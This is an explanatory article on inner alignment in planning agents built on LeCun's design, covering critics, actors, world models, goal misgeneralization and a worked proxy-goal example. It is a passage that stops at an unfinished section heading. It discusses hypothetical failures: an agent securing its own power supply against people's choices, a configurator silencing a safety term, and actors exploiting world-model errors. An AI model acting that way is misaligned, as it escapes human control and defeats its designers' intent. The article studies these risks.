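# Inner alignment in planning agents: can a learned actor or world model pursue goals other than the explicit cost?

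## What are the parts of a planning agent, and where does inner alignment arise in it?

A planning agent is an AI system that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the actions whose predicted results score best. Control engineers have long used this method, called model-predictive control, with a handwritten predictive model and scoring rule. Newer designs replace the handwritten model with a neural network that learns from data how the world responds to actions. Many add other learned networks that shorten the search for actions or estimate what happens beyond the point where the search stops.

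Designers can still write the scoring rule themselves, as a cost function that returns a low number for predicted situations they want and a high number for those they don't. This function, the explicit cost, puts the agent's intended goal in the source code, and the search looks for plans that score well by it. But the search relies on learned parts. Training adjusts a network until it does well on a training objective in the training situations, and the network may end up with tendencies that nobody wrote down. Inner alignment is the match between what a trained system pursues and the objective it was trained on. To find out whether a planning agent has it, we first need to know which parts people write and which parts training produces.

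### The modules in LeCun's proposal

Much of the debate is about an agent design that Yann LeCun proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), while he was at Meta. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs. He calls the text a position paper, claims no priority for its ideas, and expected that making the whole design work would probably take many years. The agent has six main parts, plus a short-term memory that stores states and their costs.

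| Part | What it does | Fixed or trained |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns sensor readings into a latent state, a compact vector that represents the situation | Trained |
| World model | Predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action | Trained, mainly by comparing predictions with what follows |
| Intrinsic cost | Gives a state a single number, the "energy" or discomfort | Fixed |
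| Critic | Estimates intrinsic cost that is still to come | Trained on stored states and the costs that followed them |
| Actor | Proposes and selects actions | Partly each: a programmed search and a trained network |
| Configurator | Sets up the other parts for the task at hand | Learned, by a method that LeCun leaves open |

LeCun's actor module includes both a planner, the procedure that searches over action sequences, and a learned network that outputs an action directly. Here, "actor" means only that network, which machine-learning researchers also call the policy.

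LeCun's intrinsic cost is one version of an explicit cost. It is a sum of terms, each of which gives the agent a drive. For a robot, he suggests terms for external force overloads, low energy reserves and dangerous temperatures, a term that rewards a legged machine for standing up, and social terms that make human company rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also includes a term for violating hard-coded behavioural constraints. LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost module must be immutable, closed to learning and outside modification, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

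Only the set of terms in the intrinsic cost is immutable. In his equations the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum, $IC(s)=\sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s)$, and the configurator can change the terms' relative importance by setting the weights $u_i$, so that the agent can concentrate on different subgoals at different times.

The critic learns to forecast intrinsic cost from the agent's memory. During planning, the agent stores triplets of a time, a state and that state's intrinsic cost. Training then retrieves a state $s_\tau$ together with the intrinsic cost at a later time, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error $\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau)\rVert^2$, where $TC$ ("trainable cost") is the critic's output. In LeCun's design, the critic also represents subgoals, and some of its terms may come from watching human experts and inferring what objective they seem to be optimising. LeCun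 writes that an agent of this kind differs from a classical controller because its world model and cost function are learned, but this is true only of the critic's part of the cost, since the intrinsic cost is not learned.

### Planning, and acting without a plan

LeCun calls planning Mode-2. The agent encodes its sensor readings as a state, the planner proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs. The planner then alters the sequence to bring the total down and repeats this until it has settled on a good one. The agent carries out the first action or the first few, looks at the world again, and starts over. In a common form the problem is

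$$
a^*_{0:T-1}=\arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}c(s_t)+V(s_T)\right],\qquad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t).
$$

Here $s_0$ is the encoded present, $f$ the world model, $c$ the explicit cost, $T$ the planning horizon (how many steps ahead the planner looks) and $V$ the critic's estimate of all the cost after the horizon. LeCun's formula differs slightly, adding the intrinsic cost and the critic's output at every predicted step. This can count some costs twice if the critic only forecasts future cost, but it makes more sense if the critic also encodes subgoals. The formula above adds the critic's output only at the end, to keep its role separate from that of the explicit cost.

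$c$ is the only part of the bracketed expression that people wrote. Training produced the encoder that computes $s_0$, the function $f$ that generates every later state, and $V$.

Because all the modules are differentiable, the planner can compute how a small change in each action would affect the total cost, then adjust the actions to lower it. When the cost changes abruptly or the actions are discrete, LeCun suggests tree search or dynamic programming instead.

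In Mode-1 the actor maps the current state straight to an action, $a_0=A(s_0)$, with no prediction or search. The cost module still computes the energy of the current state and stores it in memory for later training, but this energy doesn't affect the choice of action. LeCun wants this mode because planning takes a lot of computation and occupies the agent's only world model, which can serve one task at a time, whereas the agent can run several actors at once. He proposes training the actor to reproduce what the planner found. This is a form of amortization, in which a network learns to give in one pass the answer that an optimiser would otherwise compute afresh. The trained actor can then act alone or give the planner a good first guess. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an essay written soon after the paper appeared, points out that the game-playing programs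 AlphaGo and MuZero use a policy network in the second way.

LeCun describes moving from Mode-2 to Mode-1 as compiling a skill, after which the agent no longer needs to plan carefully. If the agent develops as he intends, a growing share of its routine behaviour will come from a network rather than from minimising the cost each time.

### Outer and inner alignment, for one network and for several

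The standard vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which describes a single network trained on one base objective. An algorithm such as gradient descent changes the network's weights step by step to improve its score on that objective. Outer alignment means that the objective expresses what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the trained network pursues the objective.

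Their central worry was the mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it, called the mesa-objective. Gradient descent selects networks for how well they perform in training, so a mesa-objective only has to agree with the base objective in the situations that occur there. One example in the 2019 paper is a cleaning robot that ends up optimising the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. This keeps floors clean in training, but if the robot later has a way to scatter the dust again, it will do so to have more to sweep.

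Sweeping dusty floors is a proxy goal, meaning a goal that coincided with the intended one in training but can differ from it afterwards. Other researchers later introduced the term "goal misgeneralization" for the competent pursuit of such a proxy in a new situation. A robot that merely bumps into the furniture in an unfamiliar flat is incompetent, which doesn't imply that it has the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralization also doesn't require a mesa-optimizer, because learned habits can produce it without any internal search.

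These definitions don't fit a planning agent neatly, partly because the agent is an optimizer by design. Its programmers wrote the search and supplied the objective, so finding search in it doesn't indicate a problem. Only a further search that arose through training would count as mesa-optimization.

The larger difficulty is that LeCun's design has no single base objective. The world model learns to reduce prediction error, the critic learns to reduce its error in forecasting intrinsic cost, and the actor learns to reduce its distance from the planner's actions. None of these objectives is the explicit cost. An actor can copy the planner perfectly, and so meet the definition of inner alignment, while the planner relies on a critic whose forecasts are badly wrong. A part can also misgeneralise without harming the agent's behaviour, for instance when the actor only suggests a starting plan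 and the search corrects it.

We therefore need to ask about inner alignment in each part and in the agent as a whole. For each part, we ask whether it still does what its own training objective called for when it is outside its training situations. For the whole agent, we ask what its effective objective is and whether that is the explicit cost. The effective objective is the one that best explains what the agent does, whatever its cost module contains. Outer alignment has nearly its usual meaning and concerns the gap between the explicit cost and what the designers want.

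### The claim that such agents are controllable

LeCun has argued for years that an architecture of this type gives people a kind of control that they lack over large language models. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) asked for systems that are "controllable & safe" by design rather than through fine-tuning, which is extra training applied to a finished model. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* quotes a LinkedIn post in which he restated the idea. He wrote that engineers should design the architecture so that a system can act only to pursue goals that people have set for it, and only within guardrails. He called two guardrails imperative, submission to humans and empathy, and also wanted many simple ones, such as not running people over.

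AMI Labs likewise says it aims to build systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan action sequences "subject to safety guardrails". LeCun still holds this view after this year's incidents with AI agents. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. On 12 October he told a meeting in Seoul that better system architecture and safety engineering can control the risks, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026).

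The recent remarks are mostly about containment and about agents without the kind of explicit cost LeCun proposes. They don't settle whether a trained critic or actor would remain aligned with such a cost. His LinkedIn formulation is more relevant to that question, but it is stronger than the 2022 design supports. The search in Mode-2 looks only for plans that lower the predicted cost, but nothing in the architecture restricts the actor in Mode-1 to actions that serve the objective. Its actions depend on its training, and the cost module only records the result.

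It is also somewhat unclear whether a guardrail is a cost term or a hard constraint. LeCun's paper refers to "cost terms that implement safety guardrails". Other terms can outweigh a cost term. If breaking through a barrier adds 5 to the total and waiting adds 8, the planner breaks through. AMI Labs' phrase "subject to" suggests a hard constraint, which would rule out breaking through whatever the totals were. The constraint would be the stronger protection, though the planner would still be checking it against predicted states rather than actual ones.

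*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) is the most detailed reply to LeCun, and is mainly about the cost itself. Byrnes argues that drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity would push a capable agent away from human control. For example, an agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply if it works out that people might decline to recharge it. He thinks removing those drives would not help much, because the system may need curiosity to work at all, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentive. LeCun describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses at an implementation in which people label video frames for human joy, praise and pain, a network learns to predict the labels, and engineers freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. That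 network could give excellent scores to a scene of people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, thanking the machine, and the agent would have reason to look for any input that fools it. A reader objected that the cost module takes latent states as input, not raw video. Byrnes answered that this might ease the problem but would not remove it, and that people would then have to label vectors they cannot read. He does not call the problem insoluble, since some mechanism in human brains does produce kindness. His objection shows at least that making the cost immutable is a weak guarantee, because a frozen network can still be wrong.

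### Where goals can diverge if the cost is right

Even if somebody solved Byrnes's problem and wrote exactly the right cost, the agent could still go wrong in two "non-exotic" ways, according to a commenter on his post.

One problem is a critic that never becomes a good approximation of true value, which here means the explicit cost that would accrue after the horizon. In an invented example, plan A costs 4 up to the horizon and 6 afterwards, while plan B costs 5 and then 9. Plan A is better, with a total explicit cost of 10 against 14. But if the critic gets A right and estimates B's later cost as 3, the planner computes a total of 8 for B and chooses it, even though the cost function and the search contain no error. In a footnote, Byrnes defines inner alignment for this kind of agent in nearly these terms, as whether the appeal of an imagined plan tracks its expected future intrinsic cost.

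Misjudgments of this sort begin to resemble a goal only when they follow a pattern. If some harmless feature of the environment happened to accompany low cost throughout training, the critic may predict low cost wherever that feature appears, and the planner will then use its full planning ability to seek it out. LeCun's critic could develop such errors in more ways than one that only predicts cost, because it also holds subgoals and perhaps objectives inferred from human teachers.

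The commenter's other case is an actor that learns to optimise something other than the critic's output. How much this matters depends on the mode. When the actor works alone, its tendencies determine the agent's behaviour. When it supplies a first guess, the planner can improve on the guess, but only with plans its search reaches, and a gradient-based search may settle on a plan close to that guess.

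The world model is the third place where inner misalignment could arise. A simple prediction error is enough to do damage, because the planner then minimises the right cost over a future that will not occur. Consistently biased predictions would be worse, because they would steer the choice of plan. The *Safety Implications* essay asks how separate the modules will remain, and suggests that the world model or the configurator might start to learn implicit policies, especially if designers train the whole agent end to end. Its author conceded, after a reader's objection, that LeCun never calls for end-to-end training. Yet LeCun does write that gradients of the cost can flow back through the world model, the actor and perception "for planning, reasoning, and learning". In planning, these gradients change only the proposed actions, so they do not harm the world model. But if training also adjusts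 the world model to lower the cost, the model is no longer learning only to predict.

Whether a full mesa-optimizer might form inside a module is more contested. Byrnes thinks it quite unlikely in agents of this type. One commenter on the *Safety Implications* essay doubted that training would favour a second optimizer in a system that already has one. Another replied that every module has to optimise something to do its job. This reply is somewhat persuasive, because each module's training objective applies only to that module and does not account for a planner elsewhere in the agent. It gives a reason a mesa-optimizer could form, but is not evidence that one does.

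The configurator also belongs on the list, although LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and specifies it too loosely to say much about how it would fail. Since it sets the weights on the intrinsic cost terms, it could reduce the weight on a safety term to nearly zero. The term would remain unchanged in the code but have almost no effect. LeCun warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost may make the agent's basic drives, including its safety guardrails, difficult to control. He would rather leave flexible adjustments to the critic, which protects the fixed terms by giving the learned part of the cost a larger role.

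Byrnes and the commenter also disagreed about how far to trust the names of the parts. Byrnes considers it a real advantage that a designer can point to one data structure as the world model and another as the critic, and knows what role each plays and how training updates it, even if the contents are unreadable numbers. The commenter expects the actor and the critic to develop specialised world models and planning abilities of their own, and would look at the architecture and training methods rather than the labels. Their views are closer than they seem, because Byrnes counts knowing how training updates each structure as part of the advantage. The label "world model" is informative about a network that learned only from prediction error, but much less so if the cost also shaped the network's weights.

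## How is an actor trained to replace or assist the planner?

In Mode-2, the agent solves a new optimisation problem every time it acts, often with the cross-entropy method (CEM). CEM draws a few hundred candidate action sequences from a probability distribution, runs each through the world model, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost and moves the distribution towards them. After a few dozen rounds, the distribution has narrowed to roughly one plan.

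*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) compares how often CEM and a trained controller use the world model. For a five-step plan with 300 candidates and 30 rounds, CEM needs 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 predicted transitions. The controller, which proposes a plan and corrects it three times, needs 4 × 5 = 20. It ran 3 to 49 times faster than CEM, depending on the task and the frequency of replanning. The speedup was smaller than the 2,250-fold reduction in predictions, probably because a graphics processor can evaluate many candidates at once.

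An actor saves computation by making choices that the search used to make, so it matters what the actor learned from. It can copy the planner's actions, train inside the world model, or learn to correct whole plans. The explicit cost plays a different role in each kind of training.

### Copying the planner

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. Engineers run the planner, store each state $s$ with the action $a^{\text{plan}}(s)$ that the planner chose, and fit the actor $A_\theta$ to these pairs:

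$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_s\,\lVert A_\theta(s)-a^{\text{plan}}(s)\rVert^2 .$$

This loss does not include the explicit cost, which influences the actor only through the planner's choice of action. The training data leave out the costs of the plans the planner rejected and why the chosen plan scored well, so the same examples may fit several different goals (the next section covers whether this can give the actor a proxy goal). Squared error also trains the actor to output an average when the planner chooses different actions in the same situation. If the planner sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the average of the two actions leads straight into it.

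Expert iteration turns cloning into a loop. The actor suggests actions, the planner searches with the help of these suggestions and finds something better, the actor learns to imitate the improved choice, and the next search starts from better suggestions. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way, by playing against itself. Its loss for one position is

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

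where $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of the search's visits that each move received, $\mathbf{p}$ the network's own move probabilities, $z$ the final result of the game and $v$ the network's forecast of it. The last term keeps the weights small. The result of the game trains the forecast directly, while the move probabilities learn from the search. Because both outputs share most of one network, the result also shapes the features that the move probabilities use.

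Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, brought expert iteration to simulated robots. Their agent, BMPC, plans with a relative of CEM called MPPI, which averages the best candidates according to their scores and draws some candidates from the actor. Since the planner ends with a bell-shaped distribution over actions, the actor learns to match the distribution:

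$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{plan}}(\cdot|s)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)-\beta\,\mathcal{H}(p_\theta(\cdot|s))\big].$$

KL measures how far the actor's distribution $p_\theta$ is from the planner's, so the actor also learns how spread out the planner's distribution is, which a single action would not show. The entropy term $\mathcal{H}$ rewards the actor for keeping some variety in its actions. Planning again for every training example would take too long, so BMPC stores the planner's outputs and recomputes 20 of them every ten updates. This adds 10–20% to the training time.

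### How copying errors grow

Cloning has a classical weakness. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs at most 1, and the actor errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in states that the expert would visit. An error can take the actor to states that were absent from its training, where it may keep erring and pay the full cost at every remaining step. Adding up these possibilities gives the standard bound on the total cost $J$ of the cloned actor $\hat\pi$ compared with the expert $\pi^*$:

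$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon .$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It collects training states from the actor's own behaviour:

1. Let a mixture of expert and actor, $\pi_i=\beta_i\pi^*+(1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$, perform the task, and record the states it visits. The expert's share $\beta_i$ falls over the rounds.
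2. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each recorded state.
3. Add the answers to the data from all earlier rounds, and train the next actor on the whole collection: $\hat\pi_{i+1}=\arg\min_\pi\sum_{s\in\mathcal D}\ell(\pi(s),\pi^*(s))$, where $\ell$ penalises disagreement with the expert.
4. Repeat, and keep the actor that performs best.

With enough rounds, DAgger's bound becomes $J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error that any actor of the chosen type achieves on the collected data, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the expert's later cost. If the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, $u$ is small and the excess cost grows about linearly with $T$. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the cloning bound allows 10 units of excess cost, while the main term of DAgger's bound is $0.1u$. If the expert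 cannot recover from a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's bound then loses its advantage over the cloning bound.

A planner suits DAgger because it can run a search to choose an action in any state the actor reaches. The 2010 experiments already used a near-optimal planner as the expert for *Super Mario Bros.* In BMPC, however, the planner chooses the actions during data collection, so the actor trains on states that the planner visited. DAgger's guarantee does not cover such an actor once it acts without the planner, but Wang and colleagues found that it scored almost as well as the planner on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks. This is good evidence about the training environments, but neither this result nor the two bounds cover any others.

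### Practising inside the world model

Agents in the Dreamer line, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019, train the actor without a planner to copy. The agent first records real experience and fits a world model to it. Training then starts from stored latent states and lets the actor act inside the model for a number of steps, with a critic estimating what would follow. In the notation of the planning problem above, the loss is roughly

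$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}c(\hat s_t)+V(\hat s_H)\right],\qquad \hat s_{t+1}=f\big(\hat s_t,A_\theta(\hat s_t)\big).$$

The actor is trained on the planner's objective, but training optimises network weights for average performance over many starting states instead of one action sequence for the present state. Dreamer maximises discounted reward, which is the same as minimising cost with the sign changed, and it combines critic estimates from several rollout depths. Training can follow the gradient through the world model into the actor, or it can raise the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate.

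Here the actor is trained directly on the cost, but the cost is computed only on predicted states. In Dreamer, another network, trained on observed rewards, supplies $c$. The loss does not measure whether an imagined state would really occur, so the actor can learn to exploit the model's errors. The later section on predicted costs discusses this problem.

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these errors. In *Q-Learning With World Models*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026) consider that training on imagined trajectories is too prone to accumulating bias for large problems such as real-world robotics. They train the policy and critic only on real transitions and use the world model for search when the agent acts. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still trains on imagined trajectories but uses an estimate of relative data density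 along each one to vary where the critic takes over.

### Learning to correct a plan

LePlanner keeps the world model in use while the agent acts and replaces only the search procedure. Its world model, LeWorldModel, has finished training and its weights stay fixed. The controller receives the last three camera frames and a picture of the goal, all in latent form, and proposes five blocks of five actions each. The world model predicts the latent state $\hat z_j$ after each block. From this comes a distance to the goal $z_G$, where $D$ is the number of latent dimensions:

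$$d_j=\tfrac{1}{D}\lVert \hat z_j-z_G\rVert^2 .$$

The controller takes in the predictions and distances and adjusts all five blocks together. It does this three times and returns the last plan.

For training, Bansal and colleagues take a recorded trajectory and use one of its later frames as the goal. If the recording reached that frame after $q$ blocks, the loss for a plan of $H$ blocks is

$$L=d_q+\lambda_h\,\frac{1}{H-q}\sum_{j=q+1}^{H}d_j .$$

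The first term rewards arriving on time, and the second rewards staying there. Gradients pass back through the world model, but only the controller is updated. A small penalty discourages actions that are improbable in the recorded data, because a plan made of unfamiliar actions could exploit the model's mistakes. Removing this penalty from an earlier version hardly changed the success rate (50% against 52%), but raised the share of improbable action blocks from 19% to 65%.

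The goal distance is thus both an input to the controller and part of its loss. Recorded actions affect the penalty, but the controller isn't trained to copy them. It also never receives $q$, so it has to infer from the images how soon it can reach the goal. However, its learned corrections are less general than a search. When the trained controller made more than its usual three corrections, the predicted cost fell until the fifth and then rose.

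Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, train a similar controller called RP1, which uses 9 simulated rollouts per decision where CEM uses 9,000. RP1's network receives the current plan, a critic's score for the plan's predicted end state, and the gradient of that score with respect to the plan. Training minimises the score of the final plan. The critic estimates the remaining time to the goal. Sommer and Schilling preferred it to latent distance, which can be small for a goal behind a wall even when the route through the door is long. With LeWorldModel, the critic raised CEM's success on long two-room tasks from 13% to 73%. However, the critic is itself a trained network, so the controller learns to minimise a learned score instead of a hand-written formula.

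### Horizon-reset procrastination

An earlier version of LePlanner did worse when it replanned more often. On PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped object into a target position, the controller succeeded in 88% of episodes when the agent carried out all five blocks of actions before replanning. When the agent replanned after every block, success fell to 52%. Control theory suggests that frequent replanning should help, since it gives the agent more chances to correct itself. Bansal and colleagues ruled out six other explanations, including random variation, a faulty success measure and too little time (giving the agent four times as many actions made no difference).

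The cause was the training loss, which scored the distance to the goal at the end of the fifth block, whatever the distance at the start. For a goal one block away, one plan might have distances of 0.090, 0.053, 0.035, 0.023 and 0.014 after successive blocks, while another might stay between 0.014 and 0.015 throughout. Both end at 0.014, so they get the same loss, although the second arrives four blocks earlier. On held-out data, the controller came closest to the goal at block five even when it could have arrived after one.

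This does no harm if the agent completes the plan. If it executes one block and plans again, the new plan also has five blocks, and its deadline is again five blocks away. The agent can approach indefinitely without arriving, which the researchers named "horizon-reset procrastination". They modelled the distance after each replan as

$$D_{n+1}=cD_n+b .$$

They measured $c=0.579$ and $b=0.041$, so the distance settles at $b/(1-c)\approx0.097$, however long the agent continues. Judging by the success rates, that was too far to count as success. An extra term that scored the intermediate blocks had already reduced the problem, since success with frequent replanning dropped to 18% without it.

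The fix was to score arrival at the recorded time $q$ instead of at block five. The agent then succeeded in 94% of episodes when it replanned after every block and in 88% when it completed each plan. With the new loss, $c$ fell to 0.392 and $b$ to 0.024, which puts the resting distance near 0.039. The term for staying at the goal was unnecessary for success on this task.

Horizon-reset procrastination results from a badly chosen training loss, which treated late and prompt arrival as equally good. The controller did well by that loss, so this is an outer alignment failure in the actor's own training objective rather than a goal that arose despite a correct one. A difference between how the researchers trained the controller and how they ran it made the failure worse. CEM has no trained controller, yet its success on PushT also fell, from 90% to 34%, when the agent replanned after every block.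 The researchers do not explain the drop. If their CEM scored only the last predicted state, as planners for this kind of world model usually do, the cause could again be that the deadline moves back with each replan.

The paper reports two success rates for the repaired controller on PushT, 98% and 94%, both with replanning after every block. The 98% is the best result from eleven random selections of test episodes, which averaged 94.5%. The 94% comes from the direct comparison with CEM on identical episodes and is the fairer figure. Each selection has only 50 episodes, and the researchers advise against interpreting differences below about eight percentage points.

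### When the planner and the actor part ways

A subtler problem affects agents that use a planner and an actor together. TD-MPC2, the agent on which BMPC builds, plans with MPPI and adds a critic's estimate at the end of a short horizon. It maximises reward, so an overestimated value here corresponds to an underestimated future cost. The planner chooses every real action and thereby determines what data the agent gathers. But the critic $Q$ learns from the target

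$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',A_\theta(s')\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. The action in $s'$ comes from the actor. The critic therefore estimates what would happen if the actor took over, which it never does, since the planner will choose the next action as well. The actor in turn learns to choose whatever action the critic rates highest.

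Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, explain why the resulting errors persist. When an agent acts directly on its critic, it soon corrects an overestimated action, because it tries the action and receives less reward than the critic predicted. If a planner finds something better, the agent never tries the overestimated action, so the critic's error remains. In their toy example, an agent that starts on the left always plans a path to a reward of 10 and never visits a second end state, whose value the critic overestimates. When the agent starts on the right, it heads for that overestimated state.

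Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's critic with the actor's actual returns over 100 episodes. The critic overestimated by 15% on a simple hopping robot, 231% on a trotting dog and 2,159% on a running humanoid with 61 controls. They attribute TD-MPC2's good performance on some tasks to planning, which reduces the dependence on the critic. They prove a reduction of at least a factor of $\gamma^{H-1}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount and $H$ is the planning horizon. For a discount of 0.99 and a three-step horizon, this guarantees a cut of only about 2%, so the guarantee explains little by itself.

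Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identify a similar problem in *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization*. They show that the error in one critic update can grow with the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's choices and those of the policy without search. To address this, they merge the planner and policy into a single diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action sequence step by step, with the world model guiding each step.

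Other remedies keep planner and actor separate and bring them closer together. Lin and colleagues add a term to the actor's loss:

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_\theta}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log p_\theta(a|s)+\beta\log\mu(a|s)\big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the planner's stored distribution, so the actor is trained to get high critic scores but is penalized for actions that the planner was unlikely to take. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code, and it greatly reduced the overestimates and more than doubled the average score on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for that 61-control humanoid. On two tasks, a version that only copied the planner and ignored the critic did nearly as well, which suggests that staying close to the planner mattered more than any direct signal from the critic.

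BMPC trains its actor entirely by copying the planner, and trains its critic on the actor's predicted behaviour in the world model. On seven difficult tasks, it needed an average of 90,000 steps to reach a good score, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. When Wang and colleagues tested the source of this gain, they found that using the better actor only to suggest plans brought no improvement, but using it to train the critic did. So an actor can influence the agent's behaviour through the critic it helps to train, even if it never chooses a real action.

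Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, argue that agreement between planner and actor fixes only part of the loop. Their agent, PL-MPC, starts from Lin and colleagues' version and makes three changes:

- The critic learns from three steps of reward before it relies on its own forecast.
- The planner lowers its estimate of an end state when several critics disagree about it.
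- The actor gives more weight to copying actions from episodes that really ended with a high return.

They also tested BOOM, a 2025 agent whose actor maximises the critic's score while copying the planner, giving more weight to actions the critic rates highly. The reported scores, averaged over the thirteen HumanoidBench tasks in their comparison, are 527 for BMPC, 667 for BOOM, 674 for Lin and colleagues' agent and 702 for PL-MPC. TD-MPC2 averages 362, but its training runs were shorter.

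PL-MPC's lead comes mostly from two tasks. Its score rose from 98 to 387 on a hard balancing task and from 199 to 466 on hurdles, though results varied widely between training runs. Scores fell on five of the thirteen tasks. On hurdles, removing the three-step rewards raised the average score to 530. On a real robot arm that fits a wrench onto a nut, PL-MPC succeeded in 74% of 31 trials, compared with 61% for its predecessor, but chance could easily produce that difference with so few trials. Closer agreement between planner and actor clearly helps, but the benefit of the further changes depends on the task.

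### Which systems plan when they act

The term "world-model agent" covers systems that choose actions in different ways. Sommer and Schilling point out that Dreamer doesn't plan once its actor is trained. PlaNet and DINO-WM instead search for actions with CEM. GC-IDM, one of the cloned policies that LePlanner tests, computes the next action in one pass from the current state, the goal and the time left.

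| What chooses the action | Examples | Part played by a trained actor |
|---|---|---|
| Search | PlaNet, DINO-WM, LeWorldModel with CEM | None |
| Search together with an actor | AlphaZero, TD-MPC2 and its successors (including BMPC, BOOM and PL-MPC) | Suggests actions for the search to improve |
| Learned corrections | LePlanner, RP1 | Writes and revises the plan, using the world model's predictions |
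| Actor | Dreamer, GC-IDM | Chooses every action |

An agent can move to a different row of the table without further training. Wang and colleagues suggest running BMPC's actor alone on robots that must react quickly, which would mean choosing actions without calculating their cost. LePlanner and RP1 still calculate the cost, but they return the last plan in the sequence even if an earlier one had a lower predicted cost, whereas a search method such as CEM compares many candidates and favours those with the lowest predicted cost.

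## Can an actor trained this way come to pursue a proxy goal?

LePlanner's early controller delayed because its training loss penalized late arrival no more than prompt arrival. An actor trained on a loss without this flaw could still learn to pursue a proxy goal if the proxy always or almost always accompanied the intended goal in training.

Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels to one of two loading bays. Its explicit cost is the distance from the parcel to the bay named on the parcel's label. A lamp lights one of the bays, which is the bay on the label in 99% of training episodes and the other bay in the remaining 1%. The planner always follows the label, and the actor learns to copy the planner. Each episode has one decisive choice, when the robot turns towards one bay or the other.

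### What it costs to follow the lamp

Let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability that the actor gave to the planner's choice, as it is for AlphaZero's moves. An actor that reads the label can give the planner's choice a probability of 1, for a loss of 0. An actor that looks only at the lamp does best with probabilities of 0.99 for the lit bay and 0.01 for the other. Its average loss per episode, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

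$$-0.99\ln 0.99-0.01\ln 0.01\approx 0.010+0.046=0.056 .$$

Choosing at random at the fork would give a loss of 0.693 nats. An actor that follows the lamp avoids 92% of that loss without reading the label, and a bright patch is much easier to find in a camera image than a printed bay number. Reading the label would lower the loss further, because the lamp follower has a loss of 4.6 nats on each episode where the lamp and label conflict. Whether the network learns to read the label depends on its size, its starting weights and how long it trains. A thousand episodes contain about ten conflicts, and a large network might memorise those instead.

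If no training episode conflicts, the lamp follower can give the lit bay a probability of 1, so both actors have a loss of exactly 0. More data of the same kind would not help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization.

Now suppose the lamp's wiring changes after deployment and half of all episodes conflict. Each actor takes the turn it considers more probable.

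| | Label reader | Lamp follower |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in training, 1% conflicts | 0 | 0.056 |
| Loss in training, no conflicts | 0 | 0 |
| Correct deliveries in training, 1% conflicts | 100% | 99% |
| Correct deliveries in deployment, 50% conflicts | 100% | 50% |

The lamp follower delivers half the parcels correctly, as would a robot that chose bays by tossing a coin. But the lamp follower takes every parcel in a conflicting episode to the wrong bay, and it steers around shelves and people just as well on the way there, so the failure counts as goal misgeneralization and not incompetence.

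Training the actor on the cost inside the world model, as Dreamer does, would not remove the problem. If the wrong bay is 20 metres from the right one, following the lamp adds an average of 0.2 metres to the final distance in training. This increase is easy to overlook among the other things that affect the cost.

### Experiments with reinforcement learning

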